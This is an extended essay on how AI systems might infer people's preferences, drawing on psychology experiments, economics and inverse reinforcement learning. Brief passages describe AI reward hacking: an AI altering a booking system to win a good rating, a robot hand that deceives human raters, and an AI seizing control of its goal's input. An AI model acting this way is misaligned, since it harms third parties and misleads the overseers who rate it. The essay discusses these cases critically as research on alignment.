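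Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right, their experiments mostly show that people misjudge why they chose something, not what they wanted. The woman with the stockings was wrong about what had swayed her, but she knew that she was looking for good stockings. Some of the older experiments they review give more reason to doubt what people tell an AI they want. In one, people who were afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while hearing what they took to be their own heartbeat staying calm. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were fake, but they didn't report being any less afraid. In another, students changed their opinions after writing essays against them, and then remembered having always held the new ones. So the smoker could sincerely say that she has always wanted to stop when she has only wanted to since March. Her statement that she wants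 to stop now is probably better evidence than her account of why or for how long.

### Defending the wrong face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

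People objected on the spot in only 46 of the 354 trials in which they were handed the face they had rejected, or 13 per cent. Including trials where they said later that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26 per cent. In the rest, people explained a choice they hadn't made, with as much confidence, detail and emotion as they showed when explaining their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Others gave the reason for their original choice, such as one person who held a picture of a solemn woman and claimed to have picked her because she smiled. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness.

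*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that other researchers have replicated choice blindness in many domains, and that people sometimes like the rejected option better after receiving it. The size of the effect varies a great deal. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5 per cent of the manipulations. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that adolescents objected at once about a tenth of the time, but that detection rose to more than half when the researchers also asked them afterwards.

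That gap suggests that some people notice the switch and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 41 people choosing between colour photographs on a computer, which switched eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56 per cent of the switches as they happened. After the experimenters explained the trick, participants identified 84 per cent of the switched photographs, including most of those they hadn't reported, and rarely picked ones that hadn't been switched. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at switches they didn't report. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for them anyway.

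Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, and their results were less clear. The pupils still widened, but participants later identified only 29 per cent of the switches they hadn't reported. Neither experiment used a card trick, and everyone had five seconds to look at the picture before speaking, so the results don't show that the people in 2005 were keeping quiet about the switch. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up. Probably some people miss the switch and others are too polite or too puzzled to mention it.

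The two explanations are about equally bad for an AI that relies on what people say. Suppose it tells the smoker, "You bought the course to please your husband, didn't you?" She may agree and give reasons, either because she has lost track of her own or because agreeing seems easier than arguing. If she then comes to believe it, as people came to like the face they had rejected, the AI has helped create the desire it reports. But a quick choice between two strangers' faces hardly matters to anyone, and people objected more often when they had been confident in their choice. Nobody has shown that a woman who has tried to quit smoking for six years could be persuaded that she hadn't tried.

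### When observers call something intentional

Perhaps other people, who don't have to defend her choices, can judge them more fairly. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) tested part of this with 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half of them read a short story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other half read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

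Eighty-two per cent of those who read about harm said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read about help said that he had not helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant who doesn't care whether his order gets soldiers killed or rescues them, and 77 per cent called the harm intentional while 70 per cent said the rescue was not. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 for blame when things went badly and 1.4 for praise when they went well. *The Knobe Effect* lists replications with many other stories, in other cultures and with children.

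In both versions the chairman wants money and is indifferent to the environment, so the difference can't come from what he wants. An AI would therefore be wrong to take "she did it intentionally" to mean "she wanted it". If the smoker says, "I don't care about the smoke, I just need a cigarette," and her children start to cough, her neighbours may well say that she harmed the children intentionally, but the AI shouldn't conclude that she wanted them to cough.

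It is less clear that the neighbours have made a mistake. "Intentionally" may be a word that people use partly to assign blame, in which case the neighbours are using it correctly, and Knobe says that ordinary usage doesn't settle what is really intentional. The participants also weren't asked what the chairman wanted, and they might have given the same answer to that question in both versions.

### The self that observers approve of

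Experiments on the "true self" come closer to the smoker's case. The true self is what people take to be the deepest, most essential part of someone, as opposed to a surface self picked up from society. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) described people whose behaviour had changed and asked participants whether each change came from the person's true self. In one study, the 130 participants were more likely to say it did when the change was morally good than when it was bad. In another, with 201 participants, the answers also depended on the participants' own values.

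Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans, after committing to their methods in advance. Participants attributed an average of 2.72 out of four good changes to the true self, and 2.14 out of four bad ones, a smaller effect than in the original. In a story about alcoholism, 267 of 408 people attributed a change for the better to the true self, while 139 of 395 did so for a change for the worse. Not every story followed this pattern. In one about a boss, more people attributed the bad change to the true self than the good one.

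Participants' own values had a much larger effect than in the original study. Some stories described changes that conservatives tend to approve of, such as an atheist becoming religious, and others described changes that liberals tend to approve of, such as a sexist coming to treat men and women as equals. On a nine-point scale of how much the change came from the true self, liberals gave the liberal changes 6.11 and the conservative changes 4.89, while conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative changes 6.63. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* found the general belief that people are good deep down even among misanthropes, and in three cultures that place more weight on a person's ties to others.

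Suppose a woman prays every day, says that she wants to stop, and has paid for a course to help her leave her church. Her case has the same structure as the smoker's. A devout neighbour would probably think that deep down she wants to pray and is going through a bad patch, while an atheist neighbour would probably think that she really wants to stop and is struggling with a habit. Nearly all the smoker's neighbours agree about what the smoker wants, perhaps partly because nearly all of them think that smoking is bad. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) argue in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* that observers' beliefs about the true self affect what they think a person values, whether they call her happy and whether they see weakness of will in what she does.

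Observers also disagree about which part of a person is the true self. Mark Pierpont was a Christian who preached against homosexuality while feeling attracted to men. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Knobe reports that members of the public tend to see Pierpont's real self in his urges, while most philosophers see it in the values he endorses. An AI trained on the public's answers would give him the opposite advice from one trained on the philosophers' answers.

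These experiments show that an observer's answer partly reflects the observer's own morality. They don't show that observers are wrong about anybody, because the people in the stories are invented and there is no independent record of their true selves. The smoker's values presumably also shape her answer when she says that her cravings aren't the real her, but those are the values the AI is trying to find out. If her neighbour's values shape the answer instead, the AI may end up serving the neighbour.

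### The inner rational agent

Economists who advise governments have had a similar dispute. In an example made famous by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, people in a cafeteria take more of whatever the manager displays first. If a customer takes cake when cake comes first and fruit when fruit does, his choices don't show which he prefers. Many behavioural economists would say he made a mistake in one of these cases. They want policy to serve the choice he would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental powers and perfect self-control.

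In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this treats a person as a rational agent with stable, consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences on the way to action. (Armstrong and Mindermann's reward and planner divide a person in much the same way.) Infante and colleagues say that psychology provides no evidence for such an agent. Psychologists explain the customer's choice by how attention and desire work, and that explanation doesn't require a hidden ranking of cake and fruit.

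They support this with a thought experiment about a customer who has ordinary human feelings but reasons without error, knows everything relevant about both dishes, and has complete self-control. He may still want the cake more when he sees it first. If he acts on that desire, it is hard to say what mistake he has made, since no fact or rule of logic requires his desires to ignore how the food is laid out. Removing his errors therefore needn't leave him with one preference that stays the same across layouts.

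The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that correcting choices doesn't require believing in a rational agent inside the head. Working out what someone would choose without a particular error can be a useful guide to what is good for them, whatever psychologists find about how people choose. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already proposed a method that doesn't assume hidden preferences. The economist discards a choice only if there is evidence that the chooser misunderstood the options or their consequences. Among the remaining choices, x counts as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the smoker bought a brand because the packet wrongly suggested that it was safe, the economist discards that purchase. But if she chooses gum in the morning and cigarettes at midnight, understanding both, the method doesn't rank them.

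This answers the objection about the inner agent, but it gives an AI no guidance where the smoker needs help. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that cues such as the smell of smoke can trigger drug use that is a mistake by the addict's own standards, and that addicts know this about themselves and take precautions. An economist who accepts this can exclude the midnight cigarettes when working out what the smoker wants.

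The smoker's case supports correction better than the cafeteria customer's does. She has paid for a course because she thinks she is making a mistake, while he probably has no view about which of his desserts was the error. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), tested whether people regard their own inconsistent choices as errors. They asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, had them choose between gambles, and pointed out where the choices broke those rules. Many participants wanted to follow the rules and changed their choices to fit. This kind of correction rests on the person's own view of what counts as a mistake, so nobody has to imagine a perfectly rational version of that person. Infante and colleagues could accept such corrections, but these would cover much less than behavioural economists usually want to correct.

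### Wants that shrink to fit

Deferring to the person seems much worse when her circumstances have led her to want too little. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called such wants "adaptive preferences". His example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, and only because the grapes are out of reach. Elster distinguished this from deliberate adjustment. Few people would want to correct the preferences of a violinist with arthritis who decides to take up conducting and works at enjoying it.

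The economist Amartya Sen often cited a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Widows were generally more deprived, so Sen concluded that they had learned to expect less and complain less. Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They showed no anger until they learned from a government programme that their conditions were unhealthy and could be different.

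An AI that had studied these women before the programme could have deferred to them in every sense and still left them without clean water. Their concept of good health may have been modest enough to fit the health they had. They didn't see their contentment as a mistake, and if the AI had asked how they wanted to be understood, they might have told it not to make a fuss. The smoker's wish to stop at least counts against her smoking by her own standard, whereas these women's standards seem to have shrunk along with their wants.

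The alternative is for an observer to decide what anyone needs for a decent life, and Nussbaum has proposed a list of such needs. Hardly anyone would object to clean water, but observers are less reliable when they decide which contented people have been deprived of something. The philosopher Uma Narayan discusses veiled women in a religious community in Old Delhi. Outsiders tend to see them as either dupes or prisoners, but the women disliked some things about veiling and valued others, including the standing it gave them, and were making the best bargain they could. An observer who concluded that they had simply learned to want less would misread them. The true-self experiments suggest that observers will be especially quick to make this mistake when they disapprove of the bargain's result.

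### Asking again after reflection

An AI can criticise adaptive preferences without handing the decision to an observer by asking what the person would endorse after reflecting with better information and a real sense of the alternatives. This still uses her own standard, since she does the endorsing. Nussbaum's example supports this approach, because once the women had heard about other possibilities, they began to press the local government for clean water, electricity and a visiting health worker, and nobody had to overrule them. The approach is also compatible with Taylor's point that people can describe themselves wrongly, provided that they can come to see the mistake.

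But somebody has to choose which information people get. A smoker could spend an hour reading a leaflet on lung disease, visiting a cancer ward, or talking to a cheerful 90-year-old who has smoked for decades. She would learn something true each time, but she might come away with a different opinion. The programme in Andhra Pradesh supplied facts, but it also encouraged women to see their situation as unjust. Its critics could say that it gave the women new wants rather than uncovering ones they already had. If so, the women's later approval is weak evidence, because people often approve of whatever has shaped them.

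Reflection can also make choices worse. In a small study from 1993, Timothy Wilson and his colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, and had some of them first analyse why they liked or disliked each one. Those students tended to choose different posters from the others, and were less satisfied with their choices when the researchers phoned a few weeks later. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's account, since the students may have based their choices on reasons that were easy to put into words. Choosing a poster is a minor decision, and the study is no reason to stop thinking about serious matters such as lung disease, but it means that an AI can't assume an answer is better because the person thought harder about it.

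The hardest case is someone who learns all the relevant information and keeps the same view. Suppose a woman has always eaten after the men in her family, and eaten less. She learns what this does to her health, meets women who live differently, thinks about it for a year, and says it is still right for her to eat last. An observer could say she didn't reflect deeply enough, but if the only evidence for this is her conclusion, the observer is again judging her by their own standard. Accepting her answer means accepting that her upbringing may have shaped the standards she reflects with as thoroughly as it has shaped her appetite.

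The AI could look for evidence that separates these possibilities without judging her conclusion. It could check whether she gives the same answer when her husband isn't in the room, when she hears the arguments in a different order, and after a month of eating with everyone else. It could also ask her beforehand in which of these conditions she would trust her own judgment. If her answer depends on who she is with, she has a reason, by her own standards, to doubt it. If it never changes, anyone who puts more food on her plate may be right to do so, but they are acting on their own view of what is good for her and shouldn't tell her it was what she wanted.

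## How does the choice change value-learning methods?

The designers of a value-learning method can overrule people without noticing, whereas anyone who puts more food on that woman's plate knows that she disagrees. The designers' decision about what counts as a mistake may be one number in a formula, and they may have copied it along with the rest of the formula.

### A craving of size two

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of how people get from what they want to what they do. Researchers commonly use Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people usually take the better option and otherwise err at random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the formula as

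P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that someone makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from it. The inverse temperature, β, measures how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random when β is 0 and almost never makes a mistake when it is very large.

Suppose the smoker can have a cigarette or a piece of nicotine gum, and takes the cigarette eight times out of ten. With β set to 1, the formula gives odds of e^d that she takes the cigarette, where d is her reward for the cigarette minus her reward for the gum. Her choices give odds of four to one, so d is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the AI concludes that she prefers cigarettes.

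Now suppose the designers add a craving term of 2, which makes her more likely to take the cigarette without making it worth more to her. The formula for the odds becomes e^(d + 2). The observed odds are still four to one, so d = 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, and the AI concludes that she prefers gum. Both models match her choices exactly, as we would expect from the planner and reward theorem.

Somebody therefore has to set the craving term. An economist who takes choices at face value sets it at 0. At 1, the craving multiplies the smoker's odds of taking the cigarette by about 2.7, and the inferred preference is still for cigarettes. The preference reverses once the craving multiplies the odds by more than four, so a term of 2, which multiplies them by about 7.4, is enough to reverse it. The smoker may have a view about the right value, but she would have to turn "I hardly even like them any more"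 into a number.

An experimenter could measure how strong the craving is. If the smoker takes the cigarette 80 per cent of the time on ordinary days and 35 per cent of the time when a drug has removed the craving, the craving is worth about 2 in the formula. But having a measurable effect doesn't make the craving an error. Hunger also has a large effect on what people order, and hardly anyone would subtract it before working out what they want for dinner.

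For some purposes, the choice of standards doesn't matter. Rawat and Rust describe how engineers infer rewards from human drivers and use them to guide self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads. If the car drives well, its reward function doesn't have to match exactly what the drivers cared about. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, contrast this kind of imitation with preference elicitation, where the reward function has to capture what the person wants.

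### Before and after buying the membership

Skalse and Abate study people whose preferences reverse as a reward gets closer. Behavioural research suggests that people discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. In their example, k is 1, and the rewards are −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 for the benefits one step after that. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

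A resolute person sticks to the first calculation and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and never buys the membership. Someone who pays for a course on quitting and doesn't turn up looks naive, but an AI that has worked this out must still decide whether to act on the first calculation or the second. Skalse and Abate say that "better policy" no longer has an unambiguous meaning.

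They also prove that the AI can't avoid the problem by working out what she would do if she weighed the future consistently. Even if it knows exactly how she discounts, knows that she is naive, and has unlimited data, in nearly every environment some other reward function would explain her behaviour equally well but imply a different course of action for a consistent version of her. She could help by asking the AI to hold her to the plan she made beforehand, but the AI can't infer that request from her attendance record.

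### How wrong can the model be?

Designers who have decided what counts as an error can still get the details of their model wrong. If the smoker's β is 2 and the AI assumes it is 1, the AI doubles the differences between her rewards but keeps them in the right order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats a wrong β as a change of scale. It also shows that when a slightly mistaken goal explains someone's behaviour, an AI using the inferred reward does roughly as well in new situations as the person would have done alone. That is more reassuring when the person is an expert than when she is a smoker who wants help because she does badly on her own.

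Other errors are much more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider an AI that is slightly wrong about how heavily someone discounts the future. They show that, however small this mistake is, the standard models can't guarantee an error in the inferred reward below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same is true if the AI is slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to.

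The reason is that an AI can't detect rewards that cancel out. Suppose it assumes that the smoker values a reward at 95 per cent of the same reward one step earlier. It then can't distinguish a reward function that gives her 1,000 for buying a pack and takes away 1,052.63 at the next step from one that does neither. But if the true figure is 94 per cent, the two amounts no longer cancel, and the first function overvalues buying a pack by about 10.5. That is over seven times the difference the AI inferred between a cigarette and gum.

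Most algorithms favour small or simple rewards, so few would infer rewards of 1,000 to explain why someone smoked a cigarette. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the set of possible rewards might avoid the worst cases, if the set still contains the true one. They present their results as a reason for caution, and recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and combining them with other evidence.

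*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the warning to most models of how people choose. The least robust assumption is that people always choose perfectly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that this assumption tolerates no error in the model, whereas Boltzmann rationality tolerates many kinds. An AI that assumed perfect choice would have to conclude that the smoker is indifferent between cigarettes and gum, because the smoker sometimes chooses each and a perfect chooser would never choose the worse one.

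Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They accept that the worst case is bad, because with continuous actions one can always invent a person who differs very slightly from the AI's model but wants something very different. But this invented person has to behave oddly at exactly the moments the AI observed. If people's choices respond smoothly to their rewards, so that making chocolate more rewarding never makes a chocolate lover more likely to choose vanilla, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

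They tested this on simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and then on ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the AI's model of the players more realistic, its estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved.

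Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data rarely determine. They also object to Hong and colleagues' measure of error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank everything in opposite orders. The smoker's case is also harder than the landing task because nobody has an independent record of what she wants, whereas the researchers knew where the landing pad was.

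An AI that knows what kind of mistake someone makes can even learn more about what she wants because of it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever she wants, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the AI can tell which reward that is. Similarly, a smoker who overestimates her willpower may reveal that she wants to quit by signing up for a course that a realist with the same wish would think a waste of money.

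But a mathematical guarantee can also mean less than it seems to. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if a learner's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero, an AI can do well by assuming that the learner wants whatever she did last time. This rule eventually finds her best action, but it can't recover how much she values the alternatives. If a smoker isn't improving, the rule just assumes that she wants to smoke again.

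### Learning the mistakes

If nobody knows the right model of people's mistakes, an AI might learn one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If an AI attributes this to a preference for immediate rewards, it might infer that he enjoys writing through the night and delete his draft so he can enjoy it again.

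Shah and colleagues simulated people with various biases moving around small grids, and trained a neural network to learn how they planned. It's impossible to work out both how people plan and what they want from behaviour alone, so the researchers added one of two assumptions. In one version, the network first trained on thousands of tasks with known rewards. In the other, it started from the assumption that people plan almost rationally, and adjusted from there. The table gives the results for a simulated person who plans to reach a large reward but gives in to smaller ones on the way.

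| How the AI modelled the person's planning | Reward from pursuing the inferred goals, as a share of the maximum | Moves predicted correctly on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed near-rational planning and calculated it exactly | 96.1% | 24.9% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Started near rational, then learned | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Learned it with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 71.1% |

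Choosing the AI that predicted this person most accurately would have meant choosing one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. The AI that would have served the person best made the worst predictions, partly because several moves are often equally good and it couldn't tell which one the person would take.

Across all the simulated people, learning the biases worked better than assuming perfect or Boltzmann rationality when every version used the same kind of network. But the network planned poorly, which reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. Better networks may have reduced that loss since 2019, but they wouldn't remove the need for a starting assumption. In this experiment, the researchers supplied that assumption in both versions.

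More recent work also lets designers decide how much to trust different kinds of evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns from a first set of demonstrations and then from extra ones that target what it misunderstood. The method assumes that people attend to different things in the two sets, and the designers use simulated feedback to tune how much attention it assumes. An AI could weigh the smoker's everyday purchases and her considered answers in a similar way, but she might want to set the weights herself.

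### When the person knows the AI is learning

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner judges methods partly by whether they let people express their meta-preferences. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does badly here. The smoker can change the AI's conclusion by smoking less, but telling it to count her cravings as errors has no effect unless its designers have given it a way to use what she says.

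Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan proposed in 2016, gives the person more influence over what the AI learns. The two share a goal that only she knows, so the AI has a reason to watch and ask, and she has a reason to teach. Her best action may differ from what she would do alone. For example, she might refuse a cigarette she would otherwise have smoked, to teach the AI that is watching her.

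Assuming that a person is teaching lets the AI learn much more from a single act, but only if she really is teaching. If she smokes in front of the AI because she can't help it, the AI will take her smoking as a deliberate message that she wants more cigarettes. The designers choose how the AI expects her to teach, and they usually assume that she teaches well.

The AI's uncertainty helps, but someone also has to specify how evidence should change it. Suppose the AI thinks there is an even chance that the craving term of 2 counts as an error. On average, the cigarette is then ahead by 1.39 − 1 = 0.39. Now the smoker says she wants to stop. If the AI expects 90 per cent of people who want to stop to say this, and 60 per cent of those who want to go on, the chance that the craving is an error rises to 60 per cent and the cigarette is still ahead by 0.19. If it expects only 20 per cent of those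 who want to go on to say it, the chance rises to 82 per cent and the gum is ahead by 0.25. The same remark can therefore lead the AI to choose either the cigarette or the gum, depending on how often the designers think smokers who want to go on say they want to stop.

In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recommends that an AI stay uncertain about what people want, so that it doesn't jump to conclusions when several explanations fit. But she points out that uncertainty doesn't solve the problem if people's feedback is systematically biased.

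### Learning from ratings

An AI can also learn from people's ratings of what it does. Typically, a person compares two results, and a program fits a reward function that scores the preferred one higher, often using the Boltzmann formula again. The raters' standards determine which results count as good, and the designers decide which ratings to treat as errors.

Dragan gives several examples of how ratings can mislead. Someone asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the AI hacks the booking system and replaces another guest's name with theirs. The user sees only that they have a reservation and gives a thumbs up. Someone with an addiction they want to be rid of may give better ratings to an AI that feeds it than to one that says, "You really shouldn't do this right now." The first user doesn't know how the AI got the table, but the second may know all the facts and still give a rating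 they would reject the next morning.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a remedy for the missing facts. They start from an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only moved in front of the ball, and people watching on video thought it had grasped the ball and rated it well. If the AI had an accurate model of the raters' beliefs, it could credit the good rating to grasping the ball, which is what they thought they saw.

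Lang and Forré represent what happened as a list of features, each with a strength. They assume that people value the whole by multiplying how much they like each feature by its strength, then adding the results. A person's rating uses the strengths she believes the features have, which may differ from the real ones. Suppose the AI buys the smoker a vaping liquid that relieves her craving. The label says it contains no nicotine, but it does. She values relief at 3 and nicotine at −5, and both have a strength of 1, so the liquid is really worth −2 to her. She rates it 3 because she believes the label. An AI that treated her rating as the liquid's real value to her would order more.

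An AI that knew her beliefs would learn from this rating that relief is worth 3 to her, but it would learn nothing about nicotine, since she didn't think the liquid contained any. If she later sees an honest label and rates the same liquid −2, the AI can work out that nicotine is worth −5 to her. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs about what she is shown cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

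The method uses the smoker's own concepts, because the features are hers. Its main practical problem is that nobody has a list of the features people think in. Lang and Forré suggest finding features in a large pretrained model that translate into the person's, but the proposal is preliminary and their paper is theoretical. Even with a complete list, the method would correct only for false beliefs. If the smoker rates a cigarette 9 out of 10 at midnight, knowing exactly what it is, the method treats that rating as what she wants.

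Steiner thinks that ratings handle meta-preferences somewhat better than they might seem to. Direct feedback could teach an AI to treat approval as evidence about what people want, instead of as something to collect. But he also worries that the AI might never learn to reason the way people would want it to. If a smoker gives a full basket a low rating, she may mean that the AI bought the wrong brand or that it should have ignored what she said at midnight, and the AI can't tell which from the number alone.

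### Telling it in words

She could explain the difference if the AI understood what she said. One way to build such an AI is to train a single model to represent both sentences and sensor data, so that it can translate a scene into a description and back. Its designers could then give it a goal in ordinary language, such as "she is living the way she wants to", and have it choose actions that make the world fit that description.

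This avoids some crude mistakes. An image classifier may learn to recognise dogs by the texture of their fur, and fail on a shaved dog or a fur coat. Training on language encourages a model to form a concept that matches the word "dog", and its designers can hope for the same with "stop smoking". But the model may also learn that the descriptions in its training data come from someone's keyboard. An AI that aims at the description could then try to control the keyboard instead of changing her life. Training on large amounts of unlabelled text and video may work against this, because most of the words in it describe the world rather than how they were typed, but this is no guarantee.

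Even a model that avoids this problem learns its standard from whoever wrote the text it was trained on. It can understand "I'm going to the gym" much as the speaker does and still interpret the speaker in a way she would reject. If most people who write about smoking describe cravings as an enemy, it may describe hers that way too, including her craving for the Sunday cigarette with her brother. She can correct it in words, which is an advantage over ratings, but the AI needs a way to use her correction to change how it models her, as well as what it says about her.

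Dragan expects advanced models to contain a lot of information about what people care about, but she worries that nobody knows how to extract it and use it to set the AI's goal. Asking the model seems promising to her, but she gave a discouraging example in 2024. A model rejected giving people a fake experience of happiness when it had to explain its answer, but approved of it when it only had to answer yes or no.

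### Reasoning like a person, only longer

An AI might instead imitate how people reason, but faster and for longer. Steiner thinks this would cover a wide range of human values. It would also respect some important meta-preferences, since a program that reasoned like the smoker would apply many of her standards for what counts as a slip, and it would apply human judgement to extreme proposals. It might avoid obvious disasters better than people do, though he admits this isn't a strong endorsement.

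The designers still choose whose reasoning to imitate and what counts as improving it. Given a hundred hours, a copy of the smoker's thinking at midnight might produce an excellent case for the cigarette, while a copy from a calm morning might produce an excellent plan for stopping. She would probably prefer the morning copy, but that choice depends on her meta-preference, which the designers would have to learn before they could build the copy. Steiner also expects a conflict between making such an AI powerful and keeping it human, because a large system built from human-like reasoning needn't share the values of its parts.

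He finds it hard to leave meta-preferences to one component of an AI while other components handle safety. Some safety methods, for example, limit an AI's side effects or the power it can gain. People can easily understand and adjust the settings of these methods, but they can't use the settings to turn one method into another. People can also have preferences about how the whole AI works. The smoker may be happy with every part of her AI and still object that the part that guesses her moods passes its guesses to the part that does the shopping.

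### A good assistant instead of a good reading

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that an AI should aim at anyone's preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change with time and context. In their view, inferring a reward function may be fine for a narrow task in which people are willing to trade off their values. A general assistant should instead follow normative standards that suit its social role, and the people with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on those standards.

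People in human roles can often follow rules without settling what someone wants deep down. A tobacconist sells a smoker cigarettes without asking whether she would rather stop, and a counsellor on her quitting course won't give her any, however much she begs. She knows roughly what to expect from each. An AI that does her shopping could have equally plain rules: repeat the usual order, ask once about cigarettes if she has said she is stopping, follow her answer, and tell nobody. Nobody would have to measure her craving, and she could object to the rules before they affected her.

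But the rules need interpreting too. If she answers "no cigarettes" on Monday morning and "get me twenty" on Monday night, the AI has to know whether the second answer replaces the first. A more detailed rule can cover that case, but there will be others that no rule covers, and a good human assistant handles those by understanding the person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this to some extent, since they want AI systems to learn what people's evaluative concepts mean. A standard for the role therefore reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the AI's need to infer what she wants.

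Reaching agreement is also difficult. Her husband, her children, the tobacconist and her health insurer all have some stake in whether an AI buys her cigarettes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject simply adding up everyone's preferences and favour contractualist methods, which look for rules that people with different aims could all accept. But millions of people can't meet to agree on rules. If designers instead estimate what those people would accept, they again need a standard for interpreting what people say and do.

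An agreed standard can also work against the person it is supposed to help. In a town where nearly everyone is devout, people might agree that a good assistant encourages prayer, and a woman who wants to leave her church would get reminders about the morning service. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reduce this danger by having many AI systems with different standards, so that she could use a secular assistant. She could then choose by her own standard which assistant interprets her values, provided that her neighbours had agreed to allow secular assistants and she could find one.

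It is also unclear which existing role's standards an AI should borrow. The tobacconist's standards suit a shop, and the counsellor's suit a course that the smoker chose to attend. An assistant that orders her groceries, reads her messages and talks to her at midnight does parts of both jobs, and people have had little time to work out what they expect of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one thesis. The smoker's neighbours might agree quite quickly that the AI shouldn't lie to her, but take much longer to agree on what it should do about her cigarettes.

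## Which standards do today's language models apply?

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each publish a long document describing how they want their models to behave, including how a model should work out what a user wants. Researchers know much less about how the models actually behave.

### Anthropic's instructions for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* lists five things that Claude should pay attention to when someone asks it for help. The examples are Anthropic's.

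| What Claude should attend to | Example | Whose standard |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires: what the user is asking for, taken neither too literally nor too freely | Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several | The user's words, but Claude judges how literally she means them |
| Final goals: the reason behind the request | Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention any others it notices | The user's aims, as an observer infers them |
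| Background desiderata: requirements she might not mention even if asked about her goals | She probably doesn't want the program rewritten in another language | The user's, though asking her may not reveal them |
| Autonomy: her right to decide about her own life | Claude can object to how she wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it her way | The user's |
| Wellbeing: her long-term flourishing | She says her boss will fire her if the code doesn't work, and Claude considers whether to say something about the stress | An observer's |

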